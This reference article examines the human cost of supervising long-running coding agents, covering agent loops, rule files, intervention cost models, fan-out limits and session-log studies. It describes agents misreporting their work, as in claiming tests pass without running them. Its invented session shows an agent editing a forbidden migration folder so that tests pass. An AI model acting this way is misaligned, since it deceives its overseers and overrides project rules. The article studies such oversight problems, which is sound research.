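# The human work of supervising long-running coding agents that depart from established practice

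## What oversight of a coding agent involves

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to carry out a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Earlier chat assistants replied with text that the programmer had to apply by hand, whereas an agent changes the project directly. Anthropic describes the person's role as watching the agent, redirecting it or stepping away.

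Someone who leaves an agent to work alone still has to read what it changed, check whether it works and fix whatever does not fit the project. The oversight burden is the human time and attention spent directing, watching, correcting and checking an agent, including maintaining its rules. Part of this burden comes from agents departing from established practice, meaning the written rules, unwritten conventions and normal engineering procedure that a project expects its contributors to follow.

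### How a session runs

A session is one continuous exchange between a person and an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the person's request into one long prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a closing message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a closing message. Control then passes to the person, who reads the message and writes the next prompt.

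Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in a login module. The agent runs the tests and three fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file, runs the tests again, and reports that all three pass. The guide counts this as four turns because it uses "turn" for each step of the model inside the loop. Bolin uses "turn" for one human message and everything the agent does until it stops for the next one, which makes the whole example a single turn. This usage is more useful for studying human work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of almost 18,000 recorded sessions, measures turns in the same way. Most turns in its Claude Code data were short, but about one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

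A coding agent's loop ends when the model stops requesting tools. The basic loop doesn't check the model's final message against the code, so an agent can report "all tests pass" without having run a test. Unless the project has added an automatic check, the person supervising the agent has to check the message.

People can also act before a turn ends. They can interrupt the agent by pressing escape, which stops it at once and cancels the running command, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. If they type a message without pressing escape, the agent reads it in the same turn, after the current tool calls finish. This counts as an intervention because it changes the agent's course, but it is not an interruption. Claude Code can also ask permission before every file edit and shell command. In its automatic mode, the default in current versions, a classifier instead reviews most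 actions and blocks the risky ones. With fewer permission requests, people watch less and have more to discover at the end of the turn. Pushback is a message after the turn that corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that it failed.

### The context window, compaction and rule files

Every model has a context window, which Bolin defines as the maximum number of tokens (the short units in which models process text) for one call to the model, input and output together. Codex resends the conversation history with each new turn, so the prompt keeps growing. Earlier messages, file contents and command output all take up room, and a single long test log can use thousands of tokens.

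When the conversation nears the limit, the harness compacts it by replacing the earlier part with a summary so that work can continue. Codex users at first had to run a command to do this, but Codex now does it automatically. Anthropic warns that the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A developer who wrote "leave the payment code alone" in the opening message can't be sure that the agent still has that instruction three hours later.

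*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), a technical report on the open-source agent OpenDev, describes a different failure, "instruction fade-out". The instruction is still in the context window but has less effect on the agent's behaviour as the session lengthens. To counter this, OpenDev's harness inserts short reminders when they apply. The two failures look the same to the developer, since in both cases the agent breaks a rule it was following earlier in the session.

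The usual protection against lost instructions is a rule file, a text file kept with the code that holds a project's standing instructions for agents. The most common format is AGENTS.md, and more than 60,000 open-source projects use it, according to its website. The format has no required fields. A large project can keep several rule files. The one nearest to the edited code takes precedence, and anything the user types in the conversation overrides them all. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md.

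The harness puts standing instructions into the prompt. Codex combines a user's instructions from several sources into one message, which it places before the first request and gives the same priority as that request. Claude Code includes the full text of CLAUDE.md every time it calls the model, so the text survives compaction, while a rule typed into the conversation may not. Rule files also carry over between sessions. Each new Claude Code session starts without the earlier conversation, so a correction typed in one session affects later ones only if the tool's automatic memory saved it or somebody wrote it into the file.

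A rule file is only text that the model reads along with everything else, and whether agents follow it is an empirical question. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, a guide from the foundation that maintains the format, cautions that such instructions should not replace access controls or automated checks. A hook, which is a program that the harness runs before or after an agent's action, is closer to a real barrier because it can block the action.

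### Three forms of established practice

The simplest form of oversight is a written rule, such as "do not edit the migrations folder". Migrations are scripts that change the structure of a database step by step. Each script normally runs only once on each copy of the database, so editing one that has already run leaves the live database unchanged but makes every new copy differ from it. Kearns gives nearly the same rule as a model entry: leave an applied migration alone and add a new one.

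Other practice is unwritten. Everyone on a team may use the same helper function for comparing dates, though nobody wrote down that they should. If an agent writes a second one, the code will work and no test will fail. Kearns grants that agents can pick up naming patterns from the files they read, but they cannot reliably infer the knowledge behind those files, such as which of two similar implementations the team treats as the model to copy.

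Oversight also involves procedure, the order of work that most engineers would expect anywhere, such as running the tests before reporting success. Many projects write this down too, often badly. Kearns points out that "run the tests" doesn't specify which tests, from which folder or at what stage.

A practice can move from one of these forms to another. The maintainers of Kubo, one of Kearns's examples, use their rule file to tell agents to build the program with the project's own command, because the standard Go command leaves out settings that the program needs. This was local knowledge until somebody recorded it, and an experienced Go programmer could easily get it wrong. The way to fix a violation also depends on the form. If an agent breaks a written rule that is in its context window, adding more instructions may not help. If it breaks a convention that nobody recorded, adding a line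 to the rule file might. Kearns advises maintainers to consider whether an instruction is missing when reviewers keep repeating the same correction.

### Steering and correction

Some of the messages people send during a session are planned steering, such as choosing between designs once they have seen them, asking for the next piece of work, or changing their minds. Even a faultless agent would need these. Corrective intervention repairs a departure from what the person asked for or could reasonably expect. A message is corrective if the person would not have sent it if the agent had done everything asked and expected of it. Only corrective messages should count as work caused by the agent's departures from practice.

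*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), which builds simulated users from recorded sessions, makes a similar distinction. Its model of a user separates the criteria by which the person accepted or rejected work from the conditions that led the person to raise or drop a request. Roughly, a user corrects the agent when a criterion is unmet and steers it when a condition comes true, such as when a new fact makes the user switch approaches.

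Complaints and new requests are often hard to tell apart in logs because both appear as ordinary messages after a turn. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram and then replies that it is not bad but "is missing the bike shed". The reply reads as a complaint, but nobody had mentioned a bike shed, so on the record it is a new request unless everyone on that project knows that diagrams include one.

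Researchers who label such messages in bulk have to define which ones count as corrections. Baumann and colleagues use a language model to sort prompts, and their "correction" category includes changes of requirements in the middle of a task, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". Under that broad definition, users interrupted or pushed back at about half of all prompts in the Claude Code sessions. The labelling can also err by missing corrections. Under the same instructions, "good, also add unit tests" counts as a normal next step, but the sample file on the AGENTS.md site includes an instruction for agents to add tests for the code they change "even if nobody asked". In a project with that rule, a user who sends this message is correcting the agent's failure to add tests.

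Some corrective work involves no message to the agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a breakdown only when the developer's pushback reveals it, so it excludes cases in which someone silently discards the agent's output or fixes the code by hand. Baumann and colleagues measure user effort by the number of characters people type, and they acknowledge that this misses time spent reading, reviewing and planning.

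### An invented session

The following session is invented. A developer maintains the order system of an online shop. The project's rule file contains two instructions: run the tests before reporting a change as finished, and do not edit the migrations folder.

The developer asks the agent to refuse orders that use an expired discount code. The agent edits the checkout code and reports that expired codes no longer work, but it has not run the tests. The developer reads the change, runs the tests, and sees two fail because some discount codes have no expiry date and the new comparison crashes on them. The developer reports the failures to the agent and repeats the rule about testing.

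This time the agent runs the tests, but it edits an old migration to give every code a default date instead of making the checkout handle a missing one. The tests build a fresh database from the migrations, so they now pass, and the agent truthfully reports this. The edit breaks the second rule, and the live shop would still crash because that migration ran there long ago.

The developer finds the edit while reading the change, tells the agent to undo it and asks for a fix in the checkout code. Partway through that turn, the agent starts writing its own date-comparison function. The developer stops it and names the project's existing helper. Once everything works, the developer decides that customers should see a warning instead of a refusal, then adds a line about the helper to the rule file.

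| What the developer does | Type of act | Trace in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the task | Initial instruction | Message |
| Reads the first change and runs the tests | Checking | None |
| Reports the failures and repeats the testing rule | Correction, by pushback | Message |
| Reads the second change | Checking | None |
| Has the migration edit undone and asks for a proper repair | Correction, by pushback | Message |
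| Stops the agent and names the existing helper | Correction, by interruption | Stop and message |
| Asks for a warning instead of a refusal | Planned steering | Message |
| Adds the helper to the rule file | Upkeep of rules | None |

Counting the messages after the first would give four interventions. Under a broad definition of pushback, all four could be classed as corrections, although one was a change of mind. The count would leave out both rounds of checking, which may well have taken longer than the typing. It is also unclear from the story whether the skipped tests caused the trouble with the migration, since the agent might have edited the migration in its first turn if it had run the tests then.

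Sessions like this one raise four questions. The first is how the human work accumulates over the weeks and months of a project. The second is whether an error, or the attempt to correct it, creates more corrective work, or whether errors simply cluster in tasks that were already hard. The third is whether the agent follows instructions less reliably as a session grows, since writing rules down saves little effort if the developer has to keep restating them. The fourth, on which the others depend, is how to measure the human work when the logs record only what somebody typed.

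## How to count and price human supervision

A log of the invented shop session would include the developer's five messages but not the reading the developer did between them. Pricing the supervision requires an estimate of the time spent on both the messages and the reading.

### A cost model

The model below is this reference's own. It adds up the human time that goes into one delegated task:

human time = briefing + sum over all interventions of (noticing + writing the correction + checking the result + returning to other work) + final review + rule upkeep

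Briefing is the time spent explaining the task. Noticing is the time spent finding a problem by watching or reading. Returning to other work is the time people need to get back into what they were doing before. Rule upkeep is the task's share of the time spent on rule files and hooks, so half an hour spent on a file that serves sixty tasks adds half a minute to each.

Delegation saves time only if this total is less than the time the same person would need to do the job alone to the same standard. Suppose a developer could do a job alone in 120 minutes, and delegating it takes 10 minutes of briefing, 20 of final review and 5 of upkeep. That leaves 85 minutes for interventions. If each takes six minutes, delegation saves time only if there are fourteen or fewer.

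Reading that checks one correction often also turns up the next problem, as when the shop developer read the second change and found the edited migration, and that time should be counted only once. Waiting counts as human time if the person can do nothing useful meanwhile. Planned steering also counts, although people who work alone change their minds too. The comparison has to hold the agent's code and the developer's own code to the same standard, so if a developer accepts a defect that they would not have left in their own code, the total should include the later repair.

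*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a wider ratio, which divides the value of accepted changes by all the engineering resources they consume, including computing. That ratio suits a budget, but the sum above leaves out computing because it is meant to show how much work people have.

### Six measures and two sessions

Intervention counts are much easier to collect than minutes of human work, but comparing them requires dividing by something, such as sessions or hours of agent work. The choice of divisor can decide the result. Suppose a developer intervenes four times in a session where the agent works for 30 minutes, and six times in a session where it works for four hours. The short session looks better per session but much worse per hour, with 8 interventions per hour compared with 1.5.

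The table adds more invented figures. The short session has 16 turns, one accepted change and 20 minutes of human time. The long one has 10 turns, three accepted changes and 90 minutes of human time. Every intervention is a pushback message.

| Measure | Short session | Long session | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per session | 4 | 6 | Short |
| Interventions per agent hour | 8 | 1.5 | Long |
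| Agent time between interventions | 7.5 minutes | 40 minutes | Long |
| Share of turns with pushback | 25% | 60% | Short |
| Interventions per accepted change | 4 | 2 | Long |
| Human minutes per accepted change | 20 | 30 | Short |

The same reversal can occur in real data. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) studies who later modifies the code that agents wrote. Counted by commits (saved sets of changes), agents made 11.4% of the modifications to agent code written under human supervision and 14.3% of the modifications to code by Devin, a more autonomous agent. Counted by lines, the order reversed, with shares of 9.8% and 5.7%.

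The number of interventions per session depends on where people end their sessions, which is largely habit. A developer who splits the same work into two sessions halves the figure without doing any less supervision. Sessions also vary widely in length. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues analysed 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers, including their own. At least half of the sessions contained no more than one request, so the developer had no later request in which to push back, while the longest 1% had 137 or more. An average over these sessions mostly reflects the few long ones.

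*Wink* (2026) reports a live trial of a system that automatically steers misbehaving agents back on course. Engineers' interventions per session fell by 4.2%. The agent's execution time per session fell by 4.3%, but this change was not statistically significant. If both estimates are right, interventions per agent hour barely changed. The engineers may still have been better off if the agents got the same work done in less time, but neither rate can show whether that happened.

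Counting per agent hour has the opposite weakness: it makes slow agents look better. An agent waiting for a test suite accumulates hours without doing anything that could need correcting, so replacing a fast test suite with a slow one would improve the hourly rate. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of total tool-call time.

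The average agent time between interventions is the reciprocal of the intervention rate. It depends on the supervisor as much as on the agent, because a developer who has gone to a meeting produces a long interval whatever the agent is doing.

The share of turns with pushback, which Baumann and colleagues put at roughly 46% of prompts, counts a correction to a misspelt label the same as a demand to start again. It can also rise while supervision gets easier. If an agent does in one turn what used to take five, more can go wrong in each turn, so the share may rise even though the developer writes fewer corrections overall. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) cites a study of pull requests (changes submitted for review) in which the number of interventions also didn't reflect their size. People intervened less often in agents' pull requests than in human ones (52% against 84%), but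 the interventions in agents' work took longer and changed more code.

Dividing the number of corrections by the number of accepted changes ties the count to work the developers wanted. A team can still lower the ratio by splitting one change into three. The numerator also has to include corrections to work the developer eventually discarded, or the measure will leave out the worst sessions.

Human minutes per accepted change is the measure closest to the cost model, and it is preferable where it can be obtained. However, it favours careless approval, because skipping review takes the least time. It also treats all minutes as equally tiring. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, half of whom both agreed that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. These answers are compatible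 because work can take less time and still be more tiring.

### Corrections that create corrections

So far the number of interventions has been a given. But a correction can itself go wrong, as when the shop agent responded to two failing tests by rewriting an old migration. Let r be the average number of further corrections that each correction creates. Then E initial errors lead to E corrections, which create E × r more, which create E × r² more, and so on. For r below 1 the series adds up to

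total corrections = E / (1 − r)

Correcting six initial errors at six minutes each would take 36 minutes if there were no follow-on corrections. The table shows how that time grows when there are.

| r | Total corrections | Human minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 72 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 360 |

In the earlier example, where 85 minutes were available for interventions, delegation saves time if r is below about 0.58. Reducing r by the same amount saves more time when r is high. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 saves 30 minutes, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 saves five.

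As r nears 1, the total grows without limit. At 1 or above there is no finite total, because each correction leads, on average, to at least one more. In practice, the developer eventually throws the work away, starts a new session or writes the code by hand, and the formula no longer applies.

These results are averages, and single tasks can differ greatly from them. If the number of follow-on corrections follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events), the standard deviation at r = 0.2 is about 1.5 corrections around a mean of 7.5. At r = 0.7 it is about 12.5 around a mean of 20, so a developer using the same agent on the same kind of task would have some sessions that go smoothly and others that take all afternoon.

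The formula assumes that r stays constant through the session, that corrections go wrong independently of one another, that every correction takes the same time, and that the developer eventually notices every error. The equal-time assumption is doubtful because later corrections may involve more tangled code. If each correction takes 20% longer than those in the previous generation, the total at r = 0.7 rises from 120 minutes to 225.

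A log alone isn't enough to determine r. Twelve corrections could come from six errors with r = 0.5 or from twelve unrelated errors with r = 0. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about what caused each error.

### How many agents one person can supervise

The cost model covers one task at a time. Many developers run several agents at once, and here research on robots has a head start of two decades. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring it back up. (They prefer the term "interaction effort", because much of it is thinking that nobody can time.) Dividing interaction time by the sum of the two gives the share of the person's attention that one robot takes. The inverse of that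 share is the fan-out, the number of robots one person can run:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

An agent that can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of supervision takes a fifth of its supervisor's time, so one person could run five. If the agent can work alone for only 10 minutes, one person could run three.

A coding agent's neglect time ends when the agent finishes its turn. It also ends when the agent starts going in the wrong direction, even though it still looks busy.

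In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a close variant of the equation with three types of simulated robot searching a maze. The simple type stopped at every obstacle, the second bounced off obstacles, and the most capable planned a path around those it could see. Eight people competed for prizes in eight races each, with 18 robots available. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion, which was 1.46 for the simple robots, 2.94 for the bouncing ones and 5.11 for the planners. All three types had the same controls, so the equation should have implied about the same interaction effort for each, and it did.

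That is reasonable support for the equation, though the researchers calculated interaction effort from the equation they were testing rather than measuring it directly. The prizes also mattered. In earlier trials, some paid volunteers had just waited for the time to run out, and fan-out was lower than their abilities allowed.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance by placing robots at random and timing how long they made progress. The results were consistently too high, because in actual use people saw trouble coming and stepped in early, or gave the robots shorter goals than they could have managed. How long a coding agent can run unattended on a test task is therefore a poor guide to how long its user will leave it alone. In the same experiments, slowing the bouncing robots to a fifth of their top speed raised fan-out from 1.62 to 4.44, with no change in their abilities.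 Olsen and Goodrich had already warned that neglect time favors slower robots, and counting interventions per agent hour has the same flaw.

The equation gives an upper limit, and a rather unrealistic one. With five agents that each need 5 minutes in every 25, the supervisor is busy 100% of the time, and the plan works only if the agents take turns perfectly. Real agents finish when they finish. When two need help together, one waits. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of unmanned aircraft, add this waiting time to the equation:

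fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example waits 5 minutes on average before the supervisor gets to it, the limit falls from five to three.

Queueing theory gives a rough estimate of the wait. If working periods and interventions vary randomly around their averages of 20 and 5 minutes (with exponential distributions, the standard textbook case), five agents sharing one supervisor would each wait about six minutes for an intervention to begin. On average, only 3.2 agents would be working, compared with four if interventions never overlapped. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, apply queueing theory to teams of remote pilots who share a larger number of aircraft.

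A supervisor also needs spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Staying below 70% would allow three agents in the example instead of five. Even with a low average load, a supervisor can be overloaded at times. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, calculates that one operator helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the waits can be.

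Task switching lowers the limit further because interaction time grows with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction into choosing which robot to attend to, working out its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as a command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots. Working out a robot's situation takes longer when the person has been thinking about another robot, and they suspect that this is the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. The speed experiment fits their view, since the implied effort per interaction fell from 3.51 to 2.53 as fan-out among the bouncing robots fell from 4.44 to 1.62.

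Supervising agents in different parts of a codebase probably makes this worse. A person who switches between a database problem and a page layout has to recall different code and conventions each time before writing anything useful to the agent.

### The cost of getting back to work

The least visible term in the cost model is the return to other work. Psychologists study it as an effect of interruptions. Here, "interruption" means that something calls the person away from a task, not that the person stops an agent.

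Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) reports an experiment by Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones at Cardiff University in which people did a simple seven-step task on a computer. After an interruption of only five seconds, they took longer than normal on the next step because they had to work out where they were and what they had planned to do.

Programming involves much more to remember. Before coding agents existed, Parnin and Rugaber's *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions of 85 programmers using two ordinary code editors. The paper counted a new session whenever activity resumed after stopping for at least 15 minutes, and measured the time until the programmer's first edit. Among sessions with any editing, the first edit came within a minute in only 10% and took more than half an hour in about 30%.

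Entering half an hour in the cost model for every intervention would be a mistake, because the recordings show what happened after a break but include no comparison group of programmers who had no break. Some of the delay was surely debugging or reading that the task needed anyway, and Parnin and Rugaber suggest debugging as the reason for the longest delays. Some apparent breaks may also have been work, because the editor recorded nothing while a programmer searched the web for an example. What programmers did first after a break is more telling than the length of the delay. In the recordings detailed enough to show it, they made their first edit without looking at any other part of the code in only 7.5% of sessions, which suggests that most were rebuilding a picture of the work.

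Parnin and Rugaber also cite an earlier study of software companies in which developers typically needed 15 minutes to recover from an interruption. The effect of an interruption could therefore range from a slower next step to a quarter of an hour of lost time, and the right figure for coding agents is unknown. A message from an agent should take less time to recover from than a phone call, because the developer expects it, can usually finish a thought before answering, and still has the conversation on the screen. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes to pick up interrupted work. A session's history could serve as rough notes on the agent's work, but it doesn't help the developer resume the task they left in order to answer.

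The strain of interruptions may matter more than the time they take. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. They appeared to compensate by working harder, and they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Measuring time alone would have made these interruptions look beneficial. Marsh (2010), in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, instead found that interruptions lengthened the task and had no effect on stress. This disagreement is a good reason to ask developers about strain as well as timing them.

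### Problems that nobody notices

Supervision also fails when the person doesn't notice a problem. Cummings and Mitchell measured how often this happens in an experiment with 12 people, most with military or piloting backgrounds. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each supervised four simulated aircraft through two 30-minute missions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. The aircraft flew themselves, but the operators had to watch them, replan when something unexpected happened and, at most levels of automation, approve critical actions.

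Operators took 81.5 seconds on average to solve an aircraft's problem once they had turned to it. Aircraft that had to queue for attention waited an average of 35 seconds. The average delay was 263.7 seconds when the operator had failed to notice the problem, more than three times as long as solving a problem took. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one.

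Including these delays in the fan-out equation cut the estimated number of aircraft per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of automation. The estimate fell least for the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. A developer who lets an agent run and steps in only for exceptions works in much the same way, and this evidence suggests they would still miss things.

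The largest loss came with an aid that highlighted busy periods in the coming schedule and recommended changes. Operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked aircraft that needed them at that moment. A dashboard that ranks an agent's future tasks could plausibly have the same effect.

The experiment had only three people for each kind of automation, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from it. They recorded a problem as unnoticed when an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so an operator who sat still while working out a solution would have counted as unaware. The lower capacity figures were calculated with the equation, and nobody tested whether people did better with fewer aircraft.

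A coding agent seldom needs its supervisor within seconds, so the durations don't carry over. The finding that unnoticed trouble can outweigh the time people spend on trouble they see probably does. It affects the cost model indirectly. An agent's mistake takes no human time until a developer notices it, but the agent keeps building on it in the meantime, which makes the eventual correction bigger.

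### A minimal measurement protocol

A team that wants to measure its own oversight burden can do so with fairly modest means. The log should contain:

- the time of every human message, every interruption and every permission request, and the start and end of each turn;
- the outcome of each change, including changes that the developer rejected, abandoned or later reverted;
- edits that people made by hand to the agent's code;
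- time spent on rule files and hooks, with the version of the rules in force during each session;
- for a sample of sessions, the time spent reading code, running tests and getting back to other work, from a timer or a short diary.

Only the sample covers the work that leaves no message, so it needs the most care. It is also the most intrusive part. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* recommends voluntary self-reports, aggregated data and indirect signs such as the number of context switches. It also advises researchers to treat the effects of surveillance as part of the study's design. People who know they are being timed may well review more thoroughly than usual.

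To claim that delegation saves time, the team also needs to know how long the work takes without an agent. The best way to find out is to randomly assign comparable tasks to be done with or without one, and to apply the same acceptance standard to both groups.

Two people should then label the interventions independently, without knowing which model or setup produced the session. They give each message after the first, and each interruption, one of four labels: correction, planned steering, ordinary next step, or unclear. They need the original request and the project's rule file, because whether a message is a correction can depend on them. For each correction, they also record what kind of practice the agent broke, whether the same kind of failure had come up before, and whether an earlier correction caused the fault. The last of these gives a rough estimate of r, though it relies on their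 judgement of cause.

Raw agreement between coders overstates how well they did, because two people who label at random will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 messages into corrections and everything else. One labels 30 of them corrections, the other 29, and they agree on 85 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 58, so kappa is roughly (85 − 58) / (100 − 58), or 0.64, which is moderately good. The coders can then discuss the 15 messages they disagreed on, but the team should publish the kappa from before that discussion. If a language model labels the remaining sessions, the team should test its labels against the human ones in the same way.

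Often there is no sample of timed sessions, and human time has to be estimated from the gap between the end of the agent's turn and the next message. These gaps can overstate human time because they include sleep, lunch and other work. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median gap was 1.4 minutes but the mean was 46.7, because one in a hundred lasted 13.9 hours or more. When the researchers counted every gap in full, human time made up 92.3% of all session time and averaged 7.6 hours per session. Capping each gap at one hour reduced these figures to 64.3% and 1.2 hours.

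Some limit on gaps is necessary, then, but the total depends largely on the limit chosen. Gaps of 1, 2, 4, 18 and 240 minutes add up to 265 minutes with no limit, 85 if each is capped at an hour, 37 if capped at 15 minutes and 17 if capped at five. Parnin and Rugaber could defend their 15-minute cut-off because 98% of the events in their recordings followed the previous one within a minute, so any threshold above that would have found much the same sessions. Gaps between messages to agents have no such clear dividing point. A tenth of those that Zhu and colleagues measured exceeded 20.6 minutes, and some of those long gaps must have been spent on serious review.

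Reporting the total under several limits would show whether the conclusion depends on the limit chosen. Comparing gaps with actual working time in even a few dozen timed sessions would help more, because it would show how much of a typical gap is work on the task. It would also reveal undercounting, since a developer who reads the changes while the agent is still running does work that falls outside every gap.

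None of this helps if the supervisor misses errors. A supervisor who approves every change unread will make no corrections, spend very few minutes per change and get the best score on every measure in the earlier table, which doesn't include software quality. A second reviewer should therefore examine a random sample of accepted changes without seeing the supervisor's comments. The team should also record reverts and repairs of all accepted changes for a fixed period, such as three months.

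The overlap between two reviewers' findings also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the supervisor found 12 errors and the second reviewer found 10, with 6 in common. The supervisor caught 6 of the second reviewer's 10, which suggests that the supervisor catches about 60% of all errors. Twelve is 60% of 20, so there were probably about 20 errors, of which the two reviewers found 16 and missed about 4. The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. In practice, both tend to miss subtle errors, so the true number is likely to be higher. The time people later spend repairing these errors is added to the cost of the task that produced them.

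## What logs of real sessions show about corrections

Session logs show how often people correct agents and what they complain about, but not how much time people spend reading. Two research groups have studied logs that developers made public, and two companies that make coding agents have released figures from their own records. Published correction rates range from about 5 to 46 per 100 turns, largely because they measure different things.

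### Pushback after nearly half of prompts

Baumann and colleagues collected the SWE-chat dataset from developers who had installed Entire.io, a tool that saves each session alongside the code it produced, and agreed to publish these records on GitHub. The September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories and about 229,000 human prompts. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the oversight figures cover only those sessions.

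Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. These rates stayed fairly level from January to September 2026, even though the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50%. Baumann and colleagues call this vibe coding. Users pushed back about as often in those sessions as in the others.

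The 45.7% figure relies on a small language model that read the conversation up to each prompt and labelled the prompt a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these. Two researchers checked the model by labelling prompts by hand. They agreed with each other on whether a prompt was pushback in 85 of 90 cases, and the model matched their final labels in 79 of 100. If a fifth of all labels are wrong and every mistake is in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The real error is probably much smaller because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, but a gap of a few points between two groups of sessions is still weak evidence of a real difference.

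The pushback label also covers changes of mind, which aren't the agent's fault. Baumann and colleagues separately sorted sessions by the user's dominant habit. "Mind changers", who change the goal partway through, accounted for 4.6% of vibe coding sessions and 8.0% of the rest. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects how the agent carries it out. This suggests that changes of mind are a minority of pushback, though a user who changes course once in a long session wouldn't count as a mind changer.

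Users sometimes interrupt the agent to redirect it before it has changed any code. Claude Code can draw up a plan and ask the user to approve it before it edits anything. The tool call that ends this planning stage makes up only 0.1% of all calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Other interruptions come after the agent has started on the wrong thing. In one session, a user asked for an update to a README file, the agent began running installation commands, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

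Pushback varied more with the subject of the work than with the coding mode. Work on user interfaces drew pushback on 74% of prompts, possibly because people judge a page by looking at it and can't describe everything they want beforehand. Debugging version-control metadata had the same rate, but most of those prompts came from Entire.io's own repository, which supplies about 16% of all sessions in the collection.

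Users can push back often without reviewing code carefully. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, which scans code for known weaknesses, before and after each commit. Vibe coding sessions added 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the committed code. This is a rough measure of security, because a third of the findings concern a single setting in automation files. Still, users who pushed back at the same rate let through quite different amounts of flawed code.

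The worst sessions are probably missing from the logs. If a developer throws away everything the agent did, there is no commit and the log never becomes public. Baumann and colleagues estimate how much this could lower their average success rating, which is 73.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, with ratings assigned by a language model. If abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions, including the missing ones, and each deserved a zero, the average would be 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2. They make no such estimate for pushback.

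### Surviving code and typed effort

Discarded code is another trace of trouble, and it can appear without any message. Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit an agent made, in order, marked the lines it had added, and compared the result with what the developer committed. They calculate two rates:

coding efficiency = surviving agent lines / all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = surviving agent lines / agent lines in its final version

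Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and then replaces 20 of them, so it has written 120 lines in total. If the developer commits 60, coding efficiency is 50% (60 of 120) and the survival rate is 60% (60 of 100). The rates differ because only coding efficiency counts the lines the agent replaced, which it typically does because the user pushed back.

In SWE-chat, coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%. People deleted about 30% of everything the agents wrote. Most of the deleted code seems to have been discarded for good, since 92 of 100 deletions checked manually did not reappear in the commit in any form. But deleted code was not necessarily wrong, because agents also write temporary scripts and first drafts. The averages exclude sessions in which none of the committed code came from the agent. In some of those sessions, the developer must have rejected all the code the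 agent wrote, so the true rates are probably lower.

Baumann and colleagues measure human effort by the number of characters users typed per 100 committed lines. They also measure session time per 100 lines. The median was 5.5 minutes when people and agents both contributed code, 7.6 minutes when people wrote all of it, and 10.7 minutes for vibe coding. On both measures, vibe coding seems to take more work than when people and agents both contribute code.

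That comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the divisor is all committed lines, including those the developer wrote by hand. If an agent writes 100 lines after 500 characters of prompting, the effort is 500 characters per 100 lines. If the developer then adds another 100 lines by hand and commits everything together, the figure drops to 250, although the prompting was the same and the developer did more work. Session time also leaves out every idle period longer than two minutes, so a developer who spends ten minutes reading a change without touching the keyboard adds nothing to the total.

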